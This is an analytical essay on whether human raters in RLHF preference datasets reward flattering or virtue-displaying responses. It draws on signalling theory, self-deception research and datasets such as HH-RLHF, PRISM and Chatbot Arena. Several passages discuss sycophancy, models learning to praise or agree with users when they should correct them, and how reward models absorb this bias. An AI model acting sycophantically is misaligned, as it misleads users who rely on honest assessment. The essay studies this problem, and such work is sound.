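# Status signalling by human raters in AI preference data

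## What are preference data, and what is the suspicion about the people who make them?

Preference data are records of people choosing between AI responses. Each record contains a prompt (the message someone typed to the system), two or more responses to it, and a note of which response a person picked. The person who picks is called the rater, although much of the literature uses "annotator" or "labeller". Companies that build chat assistants use these records to teach a language model which of its possible responses to give, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

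Preference data are useful because nobody can write down a formula for a kind answer or a clear explanation, but people can usually recognise one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert argues that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The drawback is that people choose for all sorts of reasons, some of which have little to do with how good the response is. One possible reason is status, meaning a wish, conscious or not, to look or feel admirable, competent or moral. If many raters favour responses that serve that wish, the assistant will learn to favour them too.

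### From one choice to a training target

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps. First, hired contractors wrote example responses, and the team trained a language model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). Next, contractors compared responses the language model had produced, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a contractor would prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

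That last step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model's score took the place of the contractors' judgments.

The link between choices and numbers is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If response A has reward $r_A$ and response B has reward $r_B$, the probability that a rater chooses A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

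The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on that difference, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change it.

Suppose a user pastes in a poem and asks for an opinion, and the reward model gives response A a reward of 1.5 and response B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73 times in 100. During training, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training a reward model consists only of reducing these penalties across thousands of comparisons.

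The same formula can also be used to infer rewards from choices. Suppose two responses to the poem give identical advice, but one opens with a line of praise for the poet. If raters did not care about the praise, they would split evenly and the fitted difference in reward would be zero. If 55 in 100 pick the response with the praise, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. That amount is added to the response's reward, and we can't tell from the total how much came from vanity rather than merit.

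Reward models can reproduce such leanings faithfully. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared Anthropic's reward models with the logistic curve and found that those trained only on judgements of helpfulness fitted it very well. A close fit helps in predicting raters' choices, but it does not correct any skew in them.

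Ouyang and colleagues trained the assistant to maximise the reward minus a penalty, $r(x,y) - \beta \log\left(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)\right)$. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\pi$ is the assistant in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the assistant from drifting far from its starting point in any direction, so it slows the learning of good and bad habits alike. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, but their target still comes from the same choices.

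One vain rater would do little damage, because individual quirks tend to average out, but a taste for praise that most raters share would remain. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the unseen group 69.6% of the time, which suggests that most of what a reward model learns is common to the raters. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, lists what the single number combines: helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, but also the annotator's psychology and culture and the annotation interface.

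RLHF assumes that a higher reward corresponds to better behaviour, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) spells out. This assumption could fail if, for example, raters were motivated by status.

### Who rates, and whose prompts they judge

User-raters judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves, while third-party raters judge responses to other people's prompts. The difference matters a good deal because a response that praises the prompt's author can flatter only a user-rater. If a poet wrote the prompt, a line of praise may well please the poet, but it is much less likely to please a contractor judging the response on the poet's behalf.

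The InstructGPT contractors mostly ranked responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers, and they had to work out what each customer had wanted. They also wrote some prompts themselves, because the project needed a first batch. Ouyang and colleagues concede as a weakness that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts". OpenAI also picked its contractors partly for thinking like its researchers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), agreement with the researchers below 75% counted against an applicant.

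The crowdworkers behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (short for "helpful and harmless") were user-raters, who judged responses to their own requests. Bai and colleagues, who collected the data, report that a worker typed a message, saw two responses, picked one and carried on the conversation from there. The instructions had workers ask themselves whether a response was a reasonable attempt to "directly help me". A recent Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), misleadingly says that the workers chose the more helpful response "as if they had written the requests" and refers to a "simulated user role", which implies that they were third-party raters playing a part.

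The Meta wording has some truth in it. Anthropic paid these people to talk to the model, and it sent its regular workers ideas for things to try, such as pasting in a Wikipedia article and asking for a summary. A worker who does that writes the prompt but has very little personal stake in it, because any praise for the article would be for Wikipedia's writing. HH-RLHF is user-rater data, but the raters' personal stakes are probably low some of the time.

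The dataset also has two halves. In the helpfulness half, workers picked the better response. In the "red team" half, they tried to make the model misbehave and picked the *more harmful* response. Only the helpfulness half can show a taste for flattery, because choices in the red team half record what workers thought was bad.

Early on, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, and Anthropic decided whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. The habits of a few articulate people could therefore have influenced much of the dataset. When Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of the same comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Role may explain some of the disagreement, since the researchers were third parties to the conversations and the workers were not. But the difficulty of the topics, rather than vanity, could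 also explain a fair part of it. When Bai and colleagues had workers review one another's conversations, those who had discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website and the clearest example of rating by users. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they set no prompts and no grading rubric. Visitors type whatever they like, read responses from two unnamed models and vote. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), they can choose A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and they see the models' names only after voting. The site then produces a leaderboard by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to whole models instead of single responses. It had gathered over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Strictly speaking, this is evaluation and not training,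 but the line has blurred. LMArena, the organisation behind the site, tells visitors that their preferences have "already changed how models are trained".

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited paid participants born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and asked each for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about something controversial. All of them are user-raters, because they wrote their own prompts. Before they started, participants also described their values in writing, and the dataset links those descriptions to their ratings, so an analyst studying display can compare what people profess with what they reward. Writing the descriptions may also have reminded participants of their better selves just before they began to rate. The researchers told the models to keep responses to 50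 words or fewer, which leaves little room for elaborate compliments.

Community Alignment, a later dataset from Meta, mixes the two kinds of rater. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) gave annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India some opening prompts and let them write others. The annotators wrote every later prompt themselves, so the same person can be a third-party rater at the start of a conversation and a user-rater one turn later. In principle this allows a comparison within one person, although later turns differ from opening ones in many other ways. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons, and human auditors checked explanations for quality.

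| Dataset | Raters | What a rater records | Size | Kind of rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses | 33,000 prompts | Mostly third-party |
| HH-RLHF | US crowdworkers, paid above California's minimum wage | A choice between 2 responses | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm | User-rater |
| Chatbot Arena | About 90,000 unpaid visitors (to January 2024) | A vote between 2 responses | About 240,000 votes (to January 2024) | User-rater |
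| PRISM | 1,500 participants at £9 an hour | A score from 1 to 100 for each of up to 4 responses | 68,371 scores | User-rater |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators at 28 to 90 dollars an hour | A choice among 4 responses | 233,319 comparisons | Mixed |

People who collect preference data have not settled whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. Lambert credits the question to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and gives sycophancy as the reason for asking it. Sycophancy means that a model agrees with or praises the user when it should correct or resist them. If someone else judges, a live conversation cannot easily continue while that person decides which response was better.

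The leading companies also don't train on these public datasets today. Professional workforces now produce most of their preference data, and some comes from ordinary users whom a chatbot asks to pick between two responses. AI systems also supply some of the judgements, but nobody outside the companies knows what share. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. Evidence from HH-RLHF or PRISM applies to the newest assistants only to the extent that the raters in those datasets resemble the people whose preferences the companies use now.

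### Three claims inside one suspicion

Put loosely, the suspicion is that raters like responses that make them look good. That runs together three claims, and they need different evidence:

1. Raters favour responses that flatter them.
2. Raters favour responses that display virtue or sophistication.
3. A status motive explains both.

The flattery claim covers praise of the rater's work, deference to the rater's judgement, and agreement with the rater's opinions. It excludes warranted agreement, such as correctly calling a good poem good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues base their whole method of measurement on this distinction. InstructGPT's data can hardly test the flattery claim, because the responses were addressed to customers rather than to the raters.

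The display claim applies to both kinds of rater. A response can show moral concern, with a reminder to think of people worse off, or learning, with a technical term or a literary allusion. A rater who picks it can associate themselves with that quality, no matter who wrote the prompt. A taste for flattery and a taste for displaying virtue can also lead to different choices. If a user describes a quarrel with a sister, a flattering response might take the user's side, while one that displays virtue might explain thoughtfully that the user owes her an apology.

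Both of these claims concern what raters choose. The third concerns why they choose it, and it can be false even if the other two are true. A rater may pick the praise because they privately enjoy it, with no thought of status. They may pick the moral reminder because they believe it will keep somebody from harm, and the learned phrasing because polish often goes with accuracy. Raters may also just be following instructions. Anthropic told its workers that the AI "should always be polite and friendly", and that helping someone through a difficult situation might involve showing empathy. Conscientious workers would have favoured warm responses for that reason alone.

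A rater who wants to look discerning might instead mark down obvious flattery, because falling for it looks foolish. So raters could have a status motive even if their dataset shows no preference for flattery.

We can't tell from choices alone whether raters are trying to look good, because a choice doesn't reveal the reason behind it. PRISM and Community Alignment did ask raters for their reasons, but a person who would adjust a choice to look good can adjust the explanation too.

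Status is only one of several things about raters that might influence their ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suspect that preferences may drift because of stress as raters work through distressing material. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded choices express no settled preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Either problem could exist alongside status signalling or be mistaken for it, because a tired or indifferent rater might also choose whatever sounds agreeable.

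The status account faces a difficulty that the other explanations do not. Showing off normally requires an audience, but Arena visitors vote alone, unpaid and anonymously.

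## Why would an anonymous rater signal status at all?

A signal is an observable act that changes what an audience believes about a hidden quality of the person who does it. Private ratings seem to lack an audience, and they also seem too easy to make to reveal much about the rater. Voting for the more compassionate of two answers on Arena takes a single click, which a callous visitor can make as easily as a kind one, so an audience would learn very little from the vote. Together, these two points are a serious objection to the status account.

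Anonymous raters may still have an audience, they may be signalling to themselves, or they may be repeating in private habits they formed in public. This section begins with the theory of signals because anonymity is a stronger objection to some kinds of signal than to others.

### Why signals usually cost something

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In its example, less able workers produce 1 and abler workers produce 2. A unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and an abler worker 1/2, counting effort and time as well as money, and doesn't make either more productive. The employer believes that anyone with at least $y^*$ units is one of the abler workers, and so pays them 2 and everyone else 1.

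Suppose $y^*$ is 1.5. Each worker compares what is left after paying for the education:

| | No education | 1.5 units of education |
|---|---|---|
| Less able worker | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Abler worker | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 |

Only more able workers find the education worth getting, so the employer's belief is correct, and each new group of applicants confirms it. The same thing happens wherever the employer sets the required level of education between 1 and 2. Below 1, less able workers would get the education too, and above 2 nobody would.

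The example depends on education being harder for one type than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Similarly, clicking on the compassionate answer takes almost no effort for either a kind rater or a callous one, so the click can't prove that a rater is kind.

But Spence also described a second kind of outcome, which is closer to rating. Suppose half the workers are of each type, and the employer assumes that anyone below the bar is less able and that those above it are an ordinary mixture. Workers who clear the bar earn the average wage of 1.5, and those who miss it earn 1. As long as the bar is below 0.5, even the less able workers will clear it. Everyone gets the education, although it doesn't distinguish the two types, because anyone who skipped it would lose more in wages than they saved. This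 can happen even if the education costs both types the same.

An act that takes little effort may therefore protect people from disgrace even if it doesn't earn them distinction. Choosing a compassionate answer might prove nothing about a rater, but choosing the brusque one could look bad. The objection that the choice takes too little effort to signal status doesn't apply to this version of the account, although the objection that an anonymous rater has no audience still does.

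Biologists reached similar conclusions when explaining how animals choose mates. In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) asked why peahens prefer males with enormous tails, which attract predators and make escape harder. He proposed that the tail is useful to the female because it is a handicap. A weaker male would not have survived with such a tail, so the tail is hard to fake.

*Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) models this mathematically. Each male chooses how much to advertise, and females estimate his quality from what they see. Females would ignore advertising that didn't reflect quality, so advertising that lasts must be reliable. Any male could then raise females' opinion of him by advertising more, so only the harm it does him can be stopping him. Better males advertise more, so extra advertising must harm a weak male more, relative to what he gains, than a strong one.

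Biologists still disagree about how to interpret this. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (2022) recounts that Grafen's model won wide acceptance for an idea first met with scepticism, but that Zahavi had used "handicap" for several distinct ideas, some of them incompatible with Darwinian logic. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, argue that trade-offs explain honest signals better than costs or handicaps do. On that view, an honest signal can require little of its sender, as long as a cheat would lose more than they gained by exaggerating. Private ratings fail even this more lenient test, because a rater who exaggerates their compassion loses nothing unless somebody checks.

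### What free talk can convey

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that people can send without giving anything up and that nobody can verify. Cheap talk can be fully informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, a guest who asks for tea rather than coffee has no reason to lie.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens when the interests of a speaker and a listener only partly agree. Suppose people's skill is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each person would like others to think them 0.1 better than they are. Precise self-reports are useless, because everyone would add a little and listeners would learn to subtract it. Vaguer reports can still be informative. If everyone above 0.3 says "good" and everyone below says "poor", a listener's best guess is 0.65 for "good" and 0.15 for "poor". A person at exactly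 0.3 would like others to think them 0.4, which is halfway between those guesses, so either word suits them equally. Everyone above 0.3 prefers "good" and everyone below prefers "poor".

Some information gets through, but "good" now covers 70% of people. If everyone wanted to seem at least 0.25 better than they are, no information would get through.

Listeners who understand how a speaker exaggerates can allow for it, so on average they are not fooled. Cheap talk misleads people who take it at face value, and training a reward model amounts to taking ratings at face value. Ratings could therefore skew a training target even if they would never persuade an employer that the rater is kind.

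### Paid raters have an audience

Paid raters are anonymous to the public but not to the people who pay them, so they have somebody to impress. Anthropic and OpenAI both looked at people's work when choosing their raters, and on crowdwork sites the "requester", meaning whoever posted the task, can refuse to pay for work. This doesn't show that raters adjust their answers for a requester, which is a question for experiments on observation.

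Signalling also depends on what the audience can see. Jordan and Kteily had people decide whether to sign petitions that called for punishing someone over a politically charged issue. Before deciding, they could read articles that opposed the petition. The experimenters varied whether another supporter of their party would see nothing, only whether they signed, or both whether they signed and whether they read the articles. People signed more when their signature was visible, and some of the extra signatures came from people who had read nothing. They read more when their reading was visible too. Similarly, a requester who sees only which response a rater chose may encourage the rater to make choices that look right, but not to read both responses carefully.

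But an audience of this kind doesn't show that raters want status. A contractor who picks the courteous answer because the company seems to like courtesy may want more work rather than admiration. Such an audience also wouldn't explain any status signalling on Arena, where visitors don't rate for an employer.

### Signalling to oneself

Some economists think people signal to themselves as well as to others, so a rater could have a reason to signal status even when anonymous. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec made the case for self-signalling in *Self-Signaling and Diagnostic Utility in Everyday Decision Making* (2003). They assumed that people are partly ignorant of their own characters and learn about themselves by watching what they do. Someone who gives money to a beggar can take the gift as evidence of their own generosity, which gives them a reason to give besides helping the beggar or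 impressing passers-by.

In simplified notation, the value of an action $x$ is

$$V(x) = u(x) + \lambda \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid x)\, v(\theta)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the ordinary benefit of action $x$, $\theta$ is a type of person someone might be, $v(\theta)$ is how pleasant it is to be that type, and $p(\theta \mid x)$ is how likely they think it is that they are that type after seeing themselves do $x$. $\lambda$ is how much they care about what they learn about themselves from the action.

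A rater might compare two answers to a landlord who asks how to evict a tenant. Answer A explains the legal steps clearly. Answer B is vaguer but reminds the landlord that the tenant may have nowhere to go. The rater thinks A is more useful and values it at 5, against 4 for B. Being a kind person is worth 10 to them and being unkind is worth 0. They would think themselves 60% likely to be kind after choosing A and 80% after choosing B. If $\lambda$ is 1, A is worth 5 + 6 = 11 and B is worth 4 + 8 = 12, so the rater picks the answer they consider less useful. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, they pick A.

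The difficulty is that the rater knows why they chose B. If they chose it in order to feel kind, the choice isn't good evidence that they are kind. Bodner and Prelec allowed for people who ignore such a motive when they judge their own actions and for people who take it into account. Taking it into account doesn't always remove the temptation to choose B. A person who feels little better about themselves after choosing B may still feel worse after choosing A, just as Spence's workers paid for an education that proved nothing because going without it would have counted against them.

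*Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2011) offers another way around the difficulty. In its model, people remember what they did better than why they did it, so a good deed done for selfish reasons can reassure them later, when the reasons have faded. This seems plausible for a donation or a career, but less so for the 200th comparison of an afternoon. A rater will probably forget both the comparison and the reason for it, so any self-signal in a rating is likely to be a brief good feeling.

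Some experimental evidence suggests that people bend private judgements for their own benefit. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (2010), which builds on Bodner and Prelec's model, reports an experiment in which people repeatedly assessed their own performance in a competitive task. A favourable assessment could raise their hopes of winning without improving their performance. People skewed their assessments in the hopeful direction, and how much they did so depended on the money at stake. Some seemed to believe their flattering assessments, while others gained little confidence from them. Because the task concerned skill and prizes rather than virtue, the experiment is better evidence for self-signalling in general than for self-signalling in moral choices.

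The small effect of any single rating also supports this theory. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that because a single vote almost never decides an election, voters are free to vote for whatever they enjoy expressing. Similarly, one comparison among many thousands barely changes the trained model, so a rater loses almost nothing by picking the answer that feels virtuous, even if it is worse, and a small warm feeling could be enough reason to pick it.

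### Habits that outlast the audience

People spend most of their lives where others can see and remember what they do, so they might behave by default as though somebody were watching. In *Signaling when no one is watching*, Jordan and Rand (2019) tested this idea in twelve experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Much crowdsourced rating has come from such workers, which makes the study more relevant here than most social psychology.

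Condemning a selfish person can make you look trustworthy, but sharing your own money is much stronger evidence that you are. Once you have had a chance to share, condemnation should therefore add little to your reputation, whether or not you shared. If people's outrage depends on how much it would help their reputation, the prediction is that those who had no chance to share will report more of it, even in private.

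In the basic game, one player received 30 cents and could split it with a second player. A third player rated, from 0 to 100, how outraged they were at someone who kept it all. Jordan and Rand randomly assigned some third players only to give this rating, while others also had their own 30 cents to share or keep in a game with different people. The selfish act was the same for both groups. Everyone was anonymous, and nobody would meet again. Other experiments replaced the outrage rating with a real punishment, in which the third player could pay 5 cents to take 15 cents from the selfish one. In some of those, reputation did matter, because a stranger would later see the third player's decisions before choosing how much money to trust them with.

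| What they measured | Players who could not share | Players who could share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage in private (0 to 100) | 35.2 | 30.2 | 8,440 |
| Paid to punish, in private | 32% | 27% | 6,076 |
| Paid to punish, with reputation at stake | 39% | 30% | 3,422 |

The private effects are small. The gap in outrage is about a sixth of a standard deviation, which Jordan and Rand call relatively small. Any gap is still surprising, since nobody stood to gain a reputation from their answer.

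Two simpler explanations don't fit the evidence well. One is that people express less outrage whenever they also have another task. But rating outrage didn't reduce sharing in the experiment that checked, where 66% of people shared when sharing was their only task and 67% when they also rated outrage. The other is that people mistakenly thought other players could reward them. In one experiment, 83% correctly said that no other player could affect their pay, and the difference in outrage remained when the analysis included only them.

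Hypocrisy is a more serious alternative explanation. Someone who has just kept their own 30 cents may feel awkward about condemning another person for doing the same. To test this, the researchers invited participants from one experiment back about two weeks later and gave all 2,056 who returned a chance to share. They assumed that those who shared would probably have done so the first time. The outrage effect appeared among these sharers, but it was more than twice as large among the others. For punishment, the effect among sharers was too small to distinguish from chance. Hypocrisy or fellow feeling probably accounts for part of the result.

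For ratings, Jordan and Rand's most interesting finding concerns careful thinkers, whom they identified with questions about the rules of the game and maths puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. In private, only the less careful people punished more when they couldn't share. The careful ones mostly kept their money in either case, but they showed the extra outrage just as much as everyone else. One explanation Jordan and Rand offer is that careful people restrain a reputational habit when acting on it would cost them money, and reporting outrage was free.

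Raters also give up nothing when they rate a chatbot's response. That seemed to count against signalling, but it may be one reason the habit survives. The statistical support for this is uneven, and a direct test of whether careful thinking mattered more in private than in public gave weak results.

We also can't tell from the study exactly whom people had in mind. After one experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had cared about looking good. Concern about seeming good to themselves averaged 3.38, to other people 2.87 and to the requester 2.74. People who scored high on one tended to score high on the others, so the three replies to the objection would be hard to separate in practice. These ratings didn't vary with the chance to share, so they don't explain the gap in outrage.

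A more direct measure did change, as people who couldn't share thought that punishing would do more for a person's reputation. This belief accounted statistically for 61% of their extra outrage in the experiments that measured it. But the researchers asked about it only after people had rated their outrage, so the outrage may have influenced the belief. They also point out that people may have wanted to express more outrage without feeling more. That distinction hardly matters for ratings, because only the expression gets into the data.

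The larger difference between the game and the rating task is that people in the game were reacting to a stranger who had kept 15 cents from somebody, while a rater comparing two paragraphs about eviction law has no wrongdoer to condemn. The experiments make private signalling plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens when people rate text.

### Could raters be unaware of it?

Most raters would probably deny that they choose responses to make themselves look good, and they could be sincere. Spence noted that a student who acquires an education "need not think of himself as signaling". A stronger claim is that people are unaware of such motives *because* unawareness is useful.

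In his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that natural selection might favour people who hide the truth from themselves as well as from others, because liars give themselves away. William von Hippel and Trivers developed the argument in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011). People who believe their own story show fewer signs of nervousness and don't have to keep track of both the truth and the lie. If caught, they may also face less anger, since an honest mistake is easier to forgive. On this account, people deceive themselves in ordinary ways. They stop looking for information once they like what they have found, judge unwelcome evidence more harshly, and remember their successes better than their failures.

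The journal published the paper with a set of critical commentaries. In one, the psychologist Robert Kurzban objected to both "self" and "deception" in the term "self-deception". He thinks of the mind as many specialised systems that don't share all their information, so one system can be wrong, to the person's advantage, without any inner self that deceives or is deceived. Ryan McKay, Danica Mijović-Prelec and Drazen Prelec questioned whether self-deceivers really believe what they say. People who insist too loudly on their own virtue often sound as though they are trying to convince themselves, which would not make them persuasive. McKay and his colleagues preferred to explain such insistence as self-signalling.

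The theory also assumes that people detect lies well enough for self-deception to be useful. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the research on lie detection in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) and found that people correctly sorted truth from lies 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If listeners are that bad at spotting lies, people seem to have little need to fool themselves first. Von Hippel and Trivers answered that most such experiments involve strangers, low stakes and no chance to ask questions, so the results underestimate how well people catch liars in ordinary life.

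Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the central claim more directly in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), with 688 people in two experiments. After a difficult mental task, they told half the participants that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Those participants became more overconfident in their private estimates before they met anybody. The experimenters also raised or lowered people's confidence with unreliable feedback, and those who became more confident were more persuasive. This is good evidence that self-deception can help people deceive others. But the benefit came from meeting people face to face, which raters don't do, so their self-deception could be at most a habit carried over from such meetings.

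In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson apply the idea to charity, education, medicine, politics and religion. They argue that all of these serve selfish ends, especially status, that people prefer not to notice in themselves. For medicine, they cite a large American experiment in which people with free care used considerably more of it than people who had to pay but, on average and by most measures, were no healthier. They conclude that much medical care is a way of showing that we care about each other.

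Other explanations fit the same facts. Patients can't easily tell which treatments work, frightened people will try almost anything, and people use more of what is free. The argument also relies on a quick inference from what a behaviour achieves to what the person wants. Giving to charity may improve a donor's reputation even if the donor thinks only of the recipient. Similarly, a rating may signal status even if the rater isn't trying to.

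*Self-deception as self-signalling* describes an influential "deflationary" view on which self-deception is just judgement biased by what a person wants, with no hidden part of the mind misleading another. A rater who honestly overestimates a flattering answer leaves the same preference data whether or not some part of them knew better. The difference matters more when researchers ask raters to explain their choices, because even an honest explanation could leave out the motive.

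### Virtue signalling and sincerity

People usually use "virtue signalling" as an insult for expressing a moral stance in order to seem moral to an audience. The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke defined a closely related idea more exactly in *Moral Grandstanding* (2016). A grandstander contributes to public moral discussion in the hope that others will think them morally impressive. They describe typical forms of grandstanding, such as piling on to a criticism that others have already made, or "ramping up", in which each speaker makes a stronger moral claim than the last to avoid seeming less committed.

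By this definition, a secret vote can't be grandstanding, because it contributes nothing to public discussion. It also can't be virtue signalling if nobody will see it. A private rater who favours moral display might be self-signalling, or repeating a habit from places where such display raises their status. Evidence about grandstanding on social media therefore doesn't necessarily apply to preference data.

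Joshua Grubbs, Warmke, Tosi and colleagues tried to measure the motive in *Moral Grandstanding in Public Discourse* (2019). Across six studies, including samples of 2,000 and 2,519 Americans, they asked people to what extent they shared their moral and political beliefs to win respect or to put others in their place. High scorers tended to have other status-seeking traits and reported more conflict over politics and morals. So at least some people admit to a status motive in their moral talk. The questionnaire can't detect a motive people don't notice in themselves, and it can't show that any particular remark was grandstanding.

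The usual reply is that moral talk is often sincere. The philosopher Neil Levy goes further in *Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous* (2021), arguing that telling others which norms we are committed to is a proper function of moral talk. He says this signalling need not be hypocritical and gives listeners useful evidence about what other people believe. Skeptic's *The Good Side of Virtue Signaling* makes a similar argument and compares removing all signalling from moral life to removing chirping from the life of birds.

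Raters can mean well and still be influenced by status, though. In Jordan and Rand's account, people's outrage is sincere, but its strength varies with what it could do for their reputation. Likewise, a rater might care about the tenant in the eviction case and still lean towards the compassionate answer a little more than that concern alone would justify.

A status motive would not necessarily make raters undiscerning. *Punitive but Discerning*, which reports eight studies of 15,472 Americans, found that the wish to look virtuous could lead people to punish even when it was unclear that anyone deserved it, but did not make them less sensitive to moral nuance. If ratings work the same way, a status motive would lead raters to choose virtuous-sounding answers more often, but they could still tell a thoughtful answer from a sanctimonious one.

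## What would status signalling predict that rival explanations do not?

A rater who wants to look kind and a rater who is kind will often pick the same response, so we can only test the status account in situations where they would pick differently. A simple model of a single choice helps us find those situations.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they now volunteer at a food bank instead of giving money, because they believe time is worth more than money, and asks how to get their colleagues to join. Response A sets out a plan and mentions that the food bank may need money more than helpers. Response B gives much the same plan, but calls the user generous, agrees that time is worth more than money, and adds a line about the dignity of the people in the queue.

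### Adding status to the model

Let the value that a rater gets from choosing response $y$ be

$$U(y) = q(y) + w\,s(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $q(y)$ is how good the rater thinks the response is, $s(y)$ is how much choosing it does for their standing, $w$ is how much weight they give to standing in that situation, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The rater picks whichever response has the higher total. With the usual assumption about the noise, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula again, and the log-odds of choosing B (the natural logarithm of the odds) are

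$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = (q_B - q_A) + w\,(s_B - s_A)$$

Bursztyn and Jensen (2017), in *Social Image and Economic Behavior in the Field*, use a similar model for acts such as voting and giving to charity. Their status term is the product of three factors: how much a person cares about a group's opinion, how much they think the group admires some trait, and how likely the group is to credit them with that trait after seeing what they did. If nobody can see the act, the term drops out.

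A reward model is fitted to raters' choices, so it learns the sum of perceived quality and status rather than each part separately. If a share $P$ of raters choose B and the model predicts a share $p$, its average penalty is $-P\ln p - (1-P)\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p = P$. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves more generally that the best possible reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly. So if raters think B is worse by 0.3 but choosing it adds 0.5 in status, the model scores B 0.2 higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly shows that, under ideal conditions, the reward leans towards or against agreement with the user in the same direction as raters do on average.

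More data doesn't separate quality from status. With 100 comparisons, a true share of 60% will usually be measured as between 50% and 70%, and with 10,000 as between 59% and 61%, but the more precise estimate still combines the two. A larger sample also can't show which feature of B earned the reward if praise, agreement and moral language always occur together. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes this point about reward models in general, since features that occur together can explain the same rankings but lead to different rewards.

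Not every rater has to share the motive for it to affect the data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a parallel example for stress, using made-up numbers. If a fifth of ratings come from people who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose some response, its overall share rises by 3 points. If the split was even to begin with, this adds about 0.12 to the response's reward.

Companies often check the quality of ratings by measuring how much raters agree, but this check can easily miss a status motive that raters share. Two raters who each independently choose B with probability $P$ will agree with probability $P^2 + (1-P)^2$. That is 50% when $P$ is 0.5 and 68% when $P$ is 0.8, so a shared bias towards B makes the ratings look more reliable. A company that drops raters for disagreeing with the majority would then tend to lose those who resisted B.

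### What an audience can reveal

To separate the two terms, an experimenter needs to change one and leave the other alone. Adding an audience should change $w$ without making the plan for recruiting colleagues any better or worse. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier describe dependence on visibility as unique to the wish to be well regarded, and they use it to detect that wish in experiments on good deeds.

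Suppose response B wins 50% of ratings made in private and 60% made in public. Its log-odds of winning are $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$ in private and $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in public. If judged quality is the same in both settings, it cancels when we subtract, and the remaining 0.41 or so is the effect of the audience. The same effect would raise a response that wins 90% of private ratings to only about 93%, so it makes sense to compare log-odds instead of percentages.

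The 0.41 measures only the part of the status motive that depends on the audience. An even split in private could mean that raters think A and B are equally good, or that they think B is worse but their wish to feel kind offsets this.

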